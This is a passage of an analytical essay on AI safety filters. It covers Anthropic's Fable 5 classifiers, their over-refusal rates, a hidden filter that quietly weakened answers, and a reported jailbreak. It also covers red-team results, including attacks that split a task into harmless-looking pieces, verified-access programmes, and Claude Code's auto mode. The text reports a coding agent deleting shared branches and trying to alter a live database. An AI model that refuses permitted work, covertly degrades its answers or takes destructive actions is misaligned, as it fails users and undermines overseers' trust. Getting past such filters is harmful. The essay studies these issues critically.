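Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The 0.05% figure for the final Constitutional Classifiers system is a share of queries, not sessions. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being refused, a session of about 100 queries would have a 5% chance of at least one refusal. Some coding sessions are that long, but the new filters were probably much more intrusive than the older weapons filters.

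The average also combines people with very different experiences, as these invented figures show:

| Subject of session | Share of all sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Security | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Everything else | 97% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | | 4.3% |

Biologists in this example would lose access to Fable 5 in nearly every session, but the company could still truthfully report a rate below 5%.

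The real filters did affect some fields this badly. Anthropic had set them to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on 10 June the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, although Fable 5 soon began answering it normally. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complains that the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the filter, although Anthropic classes secure coding as benign.

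People tend to share the most absurd refusals, so these reports don't show how common such mistakes were. Companies that test AI models have better evidence, because they put fixed sets of questions to each model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results:

| Test | Share of tasks refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents | About 35% |
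| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The filters also made Fable 5's scores hard to interpret. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Vals AI gave the model 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, which put it in second place. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions, so the filter must have flagged at least that many. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

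Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on the first group and 17.6% on the second. Opus 4.8 was a weaker model, but the diverted tasks may also have been harder. Evaluators who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to find out which model had answered, because the tool didn't record the switch in the answer.

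The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, partly so that it could investigate new jailbreaks.

A conventional over-refusal test can miss most of these false alarms. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on sensitive but harmless prompts with its classifiers and model switching active, and only 0.49% ended in a refusal on Claude.ai. A harmless question that goes to Opus 4.8 and gets an answer presumably doesn't count as a refusal, even though the user didn't get the model they chose.

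Most fallbacks were probably unnecessary, given how few users are likely to be serious attackers. If one session in 10,000 involved a harmful request and the filter caught every one, a 4% fallback rate would mean that only one flagged session in 400 was harmful. Anthropic knew that its filters would frustrate users. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline. Anthropic later argued that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. This defence is reasonable because people whose requests were flagged could still use Opus 4.8 as before, but it depends on the company narrowing the filter afterwards.

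### What the launch tests found

Anthropic's evidence that the filters stopped harmful requests was stronger for attackers who made no effort to hide. In one set of tests on writing exploits, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. An attempt counted as flagged even if the model did some of the work first.

To test the filters against evasion, Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back to an earlier point whenever the filter blocked it. SC Media reports that it completed 5.4% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 56.6% with Opus 4.8.

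A public reward programme received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though two attacks worked on individual tasks. However, participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind a similar filter rather than Fable 5, and they could not automate their attempts through the API or go back after a block. A private programme for Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none successful.

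UK AISI made more progress against the final filters. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. The institute had not finished testing when Anthropic released the model, and it warned against treating the time taken as a measure of the filters' strength. Anthropic had said it expected the filters to withstand top experts for several days, and on this evidence they did so for long attacks but not for single questions.

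### A filter that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another filter, aimed at people developing frontier AI models. It covered work such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful and didn't tell the user. Anthropic has since rewritten its description of the filter in the 319-page system card, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original. Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

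Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without equivalent safeguards. The filter would also have made it harder for competitors to catch up.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement on why it hid the filter. According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter can have a narrower target, so the company could release it quickly "with very few false positives".

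A user who sees a notice at every fallback can search for the filter's boundary, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer did with test messages. To make small rewordings less useful, Anthropic has to block a wider range of similar requests, including more harmless ones.

But hiding a filter only slows this kind of search. An attacker could ask questions with known answers, or run the code the model writes to see whether it works.

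A hidden filter also makes false alarms almost impossible to report. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the filter weakened it or the model made a mistake, so Anthropic would receive few of the complaints that might reveal an error in its estimate. If 1% of traffic concerned AI development, a filter that affected 0.03% of traffic would weaken the answers to about 3% of those requests, but everyone asking about AI development would have reason to doubt every answer.

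Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the loss of access "appalling", and critics warned that academics could no longer measure the model or use it for research in the public interest. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while undermining others who tried to do the same, increasing the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Ball's objection is partly about motive, which outsiders can't easily check, but secrecy made the suspicion harder to answer.

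Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that these requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about biology and cybersecurity. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether.

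The reversal was probably right even if it produced more false alarms. A visible fallback lowers the quality of one response somewhat, but the user can reword the request or choose another model. If the reduction in quality is undisclosed, it could leave users with an error in their research or software that they have no reason to look for.

### A reported bypass and a shutdown

Just after Anthropic announced this change, it faced pressure from the opposite direction. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and demonstrated how to exploit one of them.

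*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, says that Amazon had reportedly shared its findings with the administration, and that the White House was concerned about Chinese access.

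Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the bypass was. Anthropic says that the order gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It adds that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. It argues that if models were generally withdrawn over such findings, nearly all new releases by leading AI companies would stop.

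Anthropic published more detailed results when the restrictions ended. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If those results are correct, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already obtain easily.

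This is a good argument about the harm from those particular answers, but it doesn't show how much the bypass revealed about the filter. A method that gets a harmless answer past a filter may also get a harmful one past it with more work. The government could reasonably have worried about this, because the model behind the filter was far more capable than the models in Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic calls the bypass a borderline case that reached only into the safety margin, but it later classed writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which the filter is supposed to block, so the single exploit seems more serious than the rest.

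The government's technical case is not available, so readers have to rely mostly on tests by Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The claim that even a small model could reproduce the exploit is at least specific enough for someone with the Amazon report to check.

### The return on 1 July

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with "added security limitations" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that responses in the remaining cases don't give enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how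 many more.

The 99% figure covers one known technique, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to stop it. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences showed that such a result is weak evidence of how well a classifier would stop an attacker who adapts. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This outside support is useful, although Anthropic is the one reporting it and gives no figures.

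If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers no new ability, the stricter classifier can't have prevented much harm directly. Its main benefit was to get the model back into use, and programmers had to put up with more fallbacks as a result. If the government was right that the bypass was a sign of a deeper weakness, a classifier trained to catch that behaviour might have left the weakness in place. In either case, the improvement in safety was probably smaller than readers would infer from "over 99%".

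### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed partly because they had no shared way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

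An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many different tasks |
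| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works within one or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. The assessor can raise that level, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but can't lower it.

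Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same result today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would probably also score zero.

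The scale makes disagreements more precise. With it, the government and Anthropic could have argued about capability gain or breadth instead of whether the bypass was "narrow". But an assessor still has to judge what a technique might achieve with further work, which was the difficult part of the June dispute. Because the scale compares a jailbreak with existing tools, the jailbreak's severity score also falls when a competitor releases a capable model with weak filters. This is sensible for measuring the extra harm one jailbreak causes, but if every company reasoned this way, their standards could fall together.

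### Rewriting the biology rules

Anthropic turned to its biology filter in August. At launch, the filter had blocked almost all biology because Anthropic was worried about well-resourced groups as well as lone beginners, and because its models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

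To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then generated new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

The change mainly helped students, doctors and people with everyday health questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Researchers had to wait for a separate verified-access programme.

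The announcement gives no miss rate for the old filter or the new one. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without a miss rate, the 85% can't show how much of the gain came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk. Suppose the old filter flagged 1,000 biology requests, of which ten were harmful, and the new one flags 150:

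| Filter | Requests flagged | Harmful requests caught (of 10) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| New, if it misses none | 150 | 10 | 6.7% |
| New, if it misses half | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |

In both cases, fallbacks fall by 85% and precision rises. The cases differ only in how many harmful requests the classifier catches. Rewriting the rules could well have made the classifier more accurate, as the earlier experiments with allowed content did for Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic also had an obvious group of requests to let through, such as those for an explanation of a blood test, which are very unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. It is therefore plausible that misses rose very little, but readers cannot verify this.

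### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. It was better at hacking than its predecessor, so Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity, but changed the rules to let everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. The filter still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version while defenders usually have the source.

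According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers' bypass in June had mostly unlocked searches for flaws in source code. Less than three months after the government restricted the model, anyone could openly ask for such searches, though writing exploits remained off limits. The change fits Anthropic's view that defenders gain more than attackers when many people can find the same flaws. It also suggests that at least part of the June filter had provided very little protection.

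Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the change as roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, and 85% fewer in biology. The biology figure almost certainly reflects the August improvement, because Fable 5.1 launched with the same biological safeguards. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users had been looking to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

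Fable 5.1 blocked much less ordinary defensive coding than Fable 5 but still more than Opus 5, a less capable model with narrower filters. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5 also answers biology questions without a fallback, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. A user with a biology question could therefore do better by choosing the weaker model from the start.

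Anthropic published more about misses for this release than it had for the biology filter. The classifiers caught essentially every harmful example in Anthropic's cybersecurity test set, and Fable 5.1 was about as hard for the company's automated attacker to break as Fable 5. If robustness stayed the same while false alarms fell, the filter improved. However, the test set was Anthropic's own, and most of its examples may have been easier to recognise than an attack designed to avoid detection.

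Trajectory Labs, an outside company that tests AI safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to evade the filter. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers divided a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and in four of those sessions they obtained an exploit with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results unaided, but the testers' method was much the same as in the espionage and spyware cases. A wider margin would catch more of the pieces, but it would also block more programmers who ask for the same things honestly.

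Gray Swan's automated attacker tested the model with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. In a separate test on 24 pieces of vulnerable code, the attacker got the model to identify flaws, which the new rules allow, but not to produce a working exploit.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 still cover offensive cybersecurity, a large fraction of dual-use biology and a narrow set of tasks in frontier AI development. Anthropic calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and tells people who do routine security work to expect high fallback rates. It doesn't recommend the models for professional biology or drug development.

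Opus 5 now answers flagged questions about biology and AI development, but Opus 4.8 still answers those about offensive cybersecurity. So as Fable improves, a security worker whose question is flagged loses more by falling back to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract Fable's private reasoning get no fallback. A user who switches back to Fable may trigger the filter again, because the flagged message is still in the conversation.

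When a request is blocked before any output, Anthropic charges for it if it falls in one of the categories with the fewest false positives. Cybersecurity is not one of those categories, so its false-positive rate is presumably higher than theirs, even after the September changes.

### Complaints about false alarms and evidence about misses

From June to September, Anthropic responded to pressure from users over false alarms and from the government over a miss. Users could see false alarms as soon as they happened, and they could post examples, complain to journalists or move to a competitor. The miss became known only because Amazon's researchers had gone looking for one. Anthropic made the filter stricter within three weeks of the government's intervention. Once the model was back on sale, the changes announced in August and September mostly relaxed the filter.

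From the start, Anthropic had set the filters wider than it wanted and had promised to narrow them, so this doesn't show that it relaxed them too far. But a company that runs such filters gets constant, detailed information about false alarms and only occasional information about misses. If it responds equally readily to both, it will tend to keep narrowing the filters until somebody reports another bypass.

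Outsiders with ordinary access to the model could check part of the result by repeating Vals AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond for every version, counting refusals as failures. This would show how far the filter had narrowed in science. Measuring misses is harder, because testers need permission to attack the model and experts who can judge whether an answer is dangerous. UK AISI had both in June. If it repeated the same attacks after each change to the filters, and Anthropic published the results next to the fallback rates, readers could see whether reducing false alarms had led to more misses.

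## Verified access: different filters for different users

A filter that reads only the conversation often can't tell who is asking or why. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A drug company and someone planning a weapon might ask for help with such work in much the same words.

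A company that checks who its users are can apply a looser filter to people it has verified and a stricter one to accounts it distrusts.

### Why one threshold doesn't suit everyone

The case for doing this rests on base rates. Take the imaginary filter from the first section's table of thresholds. Suppose it checks 100,000 requests from anonymous accounts, of which 100 are harmful, and 100,000 from verified hospital and security staff, of which two are harmful. Suppose also that the company considers one missed harmful request as bad as 2,000 false refusals. The total cost for each group is then:

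cost = false refusals + 2,000 × harmful requests missed

| Threshold | False refusals in each group | Missed, anonymous (of 100) | Missed, verified (of 2, on average) | Cost, anonymous | Cost, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 | 60,050 | 1,250 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 15 | 0.3 | 30,300 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 11,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.3 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 7,000 | 5,040 |

The best threshold is 0.3 for anonymous accounts and 0.7 for verified staff. If the company used 0.3 for everyone, it would refuse 4,700 more harmless requests from verified staff than at 0.7 and catch an average of 0.28 more harmful ones. If it used 0.7 for everyone, it would miss 15 harmful requests from anonymous accounts instead of one.

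The table probably understates the benefit to security staff because it uses the same false-alarm rate for both groups. Malware researchers ask many more harmless questions that look dangerous, so their actual rate is probably higher.

But the verified group's base rate has to stay low. If four of its 100,000 requests were harmful, the best threshold would be 0.5. With more than 50, it would be 0.3, the same as for anonymous accounts. A looser filter also attracts people who want to misuse the model, so a company can't assume that applicants are as trustworthy as their profession as a whole. And if verification unlocks a more capable model, each harmful request the filter misses may do more damage.

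### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, the same month it released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and for controlled research on vulnerabilities.

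Approval gives users what OpenAI calls reduced refusals, but only on certain models:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
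| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

The exception for GPT-6 Astra covers Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval. Reduced refusals are off unless the user or developer turns them on for a request, so the standard filter still applies to the rest of an approved user's work.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be adults, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. The identity check includes a government ID, and members without a suitable key return to the standard level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations must describe their security work and the tasks they want help with. OpenAI warns that buying its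 products doesn't guarantee approval.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that a small group of testers would use GPT-6 Astra for advanced security work first, followed by Blue members. The company expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, much as Anthropic had with Fable 5. At the end of November, most Blue users still had standard safeguards on Astra. An independent researcher could therefore get a looser filter on GPT-6 Sol, but could not apply for one on OpenAI's strongest general models.

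### Tightening the filter for risky accounts

OpenAI also tightens restrictions on accounts it assesses as higher risk. For these accounts, GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of requests that could help an attacker, and the monitoring systems examine more of the account's activity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained this adjustment into the model, so it doesn't depend only on a separate classifier's threshold.

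If OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, it also sets stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. The method is the same as for suspected attackers, but the aim is to protect the user.

The two announcements about Astra don't explain how OpenAI decides that an account is risky. Earlier flags would be an obvious clue, but their value depends on the user's job. Suppose a filter flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of an ordinary user's harmless ones. A flag then multiplies the odds that the request is harmful by 95 (95% divided by 1%). Now suppose the same filter flags half of the harmless requests from a penetration tester, who attacks systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses. A flag then multiplies the odds by only 1.9. A company that simply counted flags would tighten the filter for many of the people verified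 access is supposed to help.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic was already exempting some users from its weapons classifiers in 2025, after staff checked their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. The Cyber Verification Program, which at first had a single level, extended such exemptions to security work. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that an applicant received in September, says that the filter will no longer block dual-use work such as basic penetration testing by default. The approval covered one organisation and the uses it had described. Prohibited uses such as ransomware remained blocked, and Anthropic could withdraw the approval.

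In October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | 75 |
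| Specialized Access | Attacking critical systems, such as power grids, with permission | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None | 25 |

Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

All three tiers include recent Claude Mythos models. Mythos 5.1 is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, so even an individual with Defense Access can use Anthropic's most capable model for defensive security work. Anthropic's programme is more generous than OpenAI's in this respect.

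The programme changes only the cybersecurity filters. Biologists need the separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which loosens the biology filters for professional research and development and leaves the other safeguards in place. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September, it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to admit more scientists. At that point, only a set of American organisations could use the model. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar scheme for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause high friction for some researchers.

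OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their cybersecurity programmes give no figures for approvals, rejections or the drop in false alarms after approval. Both companies warn that the filters will still block some legitimate work by approved users. The reductions of 60% and 85% that Anthropic reported for Fable's cybersecurity and biology filters apply to the filters that everyone gets, so they aren't evidence that verification works. The most useful missing figure is the rate of misuse among approved accounts, because the case for a looser threshold depends on it.

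### What applicants give up

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a product engineer, makes most of the common complaints. Claude Code had found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard interrupted the work. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to wait several days, hand over an ID card or passport and accept data retention, and might still have been rejected.

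Anthropic aims to process Defense Access applications in two days, down from a target of seven business days earlier in October. Two days is still a long time for a team in the middle of a cyberattack, so defenders have to apply before they need access. Rejected applicants can reapply after a week.

Anthropic replies that everyday secure development needs no approval, because anyone can use its general models to review code and patch known issues. By that standard, the block on the one-line fix was probably a false alarm. Verified access can reduce such errors only for people who apply, and many programmers who occasionally fix a security flaw won't think of themselves as security professionals.

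**Identity documents.** An individual applicant to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a contractor, Persona, holds the images, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. Persona may use the data only for verification and to improve its fraud prevention, and must delete it within set limits. Because Anthropic doesn't keep its own copies, the documents could leak from fewer places, but applicants still have to trust Persona.

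Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. A looser filter stops fewer requests in advance, so the company depends more on finding misuse afterwards. But a security team's conversations may contain confidential code and details of unfixed flaws.

Anthropic has softened its data-retention rule. Its earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic doesn't keep their data. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can now keep it within the programme for internal work, so techtipsy's claim that members forfeit any exemption is too broad. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems that they control. The customer would then carry out any human review by default. This would protect trade secrets, but it would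 be a weaker check if the customer were misusing the model.

Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention. An organisation that has zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber only after setting up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

### Who is left out

Red Team Access is easiest for established companies to get. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international association of security teams, or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with qualifications in offensive security, and supply a document such as a test report from the past 12 months. A self-employed tester with no public credit for a finding would fail the two-tester requirement, however skilled and honest.

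Approval for internal work doesn't cover work for clients, which is most of what a testing firm does. Anthropic requires a second application for each client service and aims to decide within about a week. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI doesn't allow members to use Daybreak for customers or other outside users, and directs members who want to do so to a partner programme.

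Anthropic excludes some applicants because of where they work or whom they serve. It considers whether somebody could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria help because identity checks can confirm that someone is a real scientist at a real institute, but not what the institute will do with the results. The planned work on the chikungunya virus, for example, was for a military research institute. However, the criteria may also exclude an honest researcher because of the laws of the country they live in.

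OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. If an applicant fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it also makes mistakes harder for wrongly rejected applicants to correct.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

Criminals already steal and resell access to AI models, and an account with a looser filter would presumably be worth more to them. In the example of the two groups, 50 harmful requests from a single stolen account would be enough to remove the case for giving verified users a looser threshold.

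Much of the companies' paperwork is therefore about security. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to add a physical key, which an attacker can't copy as easily as a password. Anthropic requires members of Defense Access to replace their API keys, the codes that let a program use the model, at least every seven days, and will stop accepting API keys for that tier from 15 December. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. If an organisation exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces there lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

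These measures do less to stop a verified employee from misusing the model, so for that the companies rely on monitoring and their right to withdraw access.

Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised, but didn't say whether anyone had wrongly gained access. At the least, some members lost access through no fault of their own.

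### The complaint that offenders use other models

techtipsy's broadest objection is that criminals don't apply for permission, because they can download models without safeguards. Some offenders do move to less protected models, as Anthropic's own investigations found. The engineer did the same for an honest reason, and used GLM 5.3, an openly available model, to confirm the flaw, repair it and check the repair. A filter can therefore drive away legitimate users as well as offenders.

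In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI concedes that identity checks won't prevent all misuse. It argues that the checks, together with its other safeguards, reduce the risk enough for it to offer powerful tools to more defenders. On this view, the alternative to verified access is a strict filter for everyone.

How well that answers techtipsy depends on how much more capable the restricted model is than the freely available ones. According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If no downloadable model can do that, attackers who have to use one lack an important capability. But GLM 5.3 was good enough for the one-line fix, so blocking Claude delayed the repair without depriving attackers of anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

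## Approval prompts in Claude Code: alert fatigue measured

Anthropic's filters on Fable protect other people from what a user might do with the model. A coding agent also needs a check that protects users from the agent. Claude Code runs commands on a developer's computer, and a mistaken command can delete files or publish a password. Its original safeguard was to ask the developer for approval before running a command or changing a file.

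An approval prompt is an alarm that sounds for almost every action. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, 999 of every 1,000 prompts are false alarms, a precision of 0.1%. Axelsson expected a security officer to ignore alarms at a precision of 2%, even though reading them was part of the officer's job, whereas a developer has to read the prompts while doing other work.

### Signs that developers had stopped reading

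According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. The company takes this as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate by itself is weak evidence of alert fatigue. Most commands are harmless, so someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them. An automated reviewer at OpenAI, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the actions it checks. Developers may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they think it is dangerous.

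Users' settings are better evidence because they show developers removing the check altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

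Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did much the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed all commands beginning with "python".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. (Some reports fall into both groups.) For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Reading such prompts more carefully would not have helped much.

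### How auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions on the developer's behalf. In August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for an agent that is trying to help but goes too far. Anthropic's internal records show that Claude has deleted shared branches (separate versions of a project's code) after misreading an instruction, and has tried to alter a live database.

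The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, among other actions. It does not check file reads or searches. Claude can also edit files inside the project without a check, because developers can normally undo those edits. More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security or skipping a required review.

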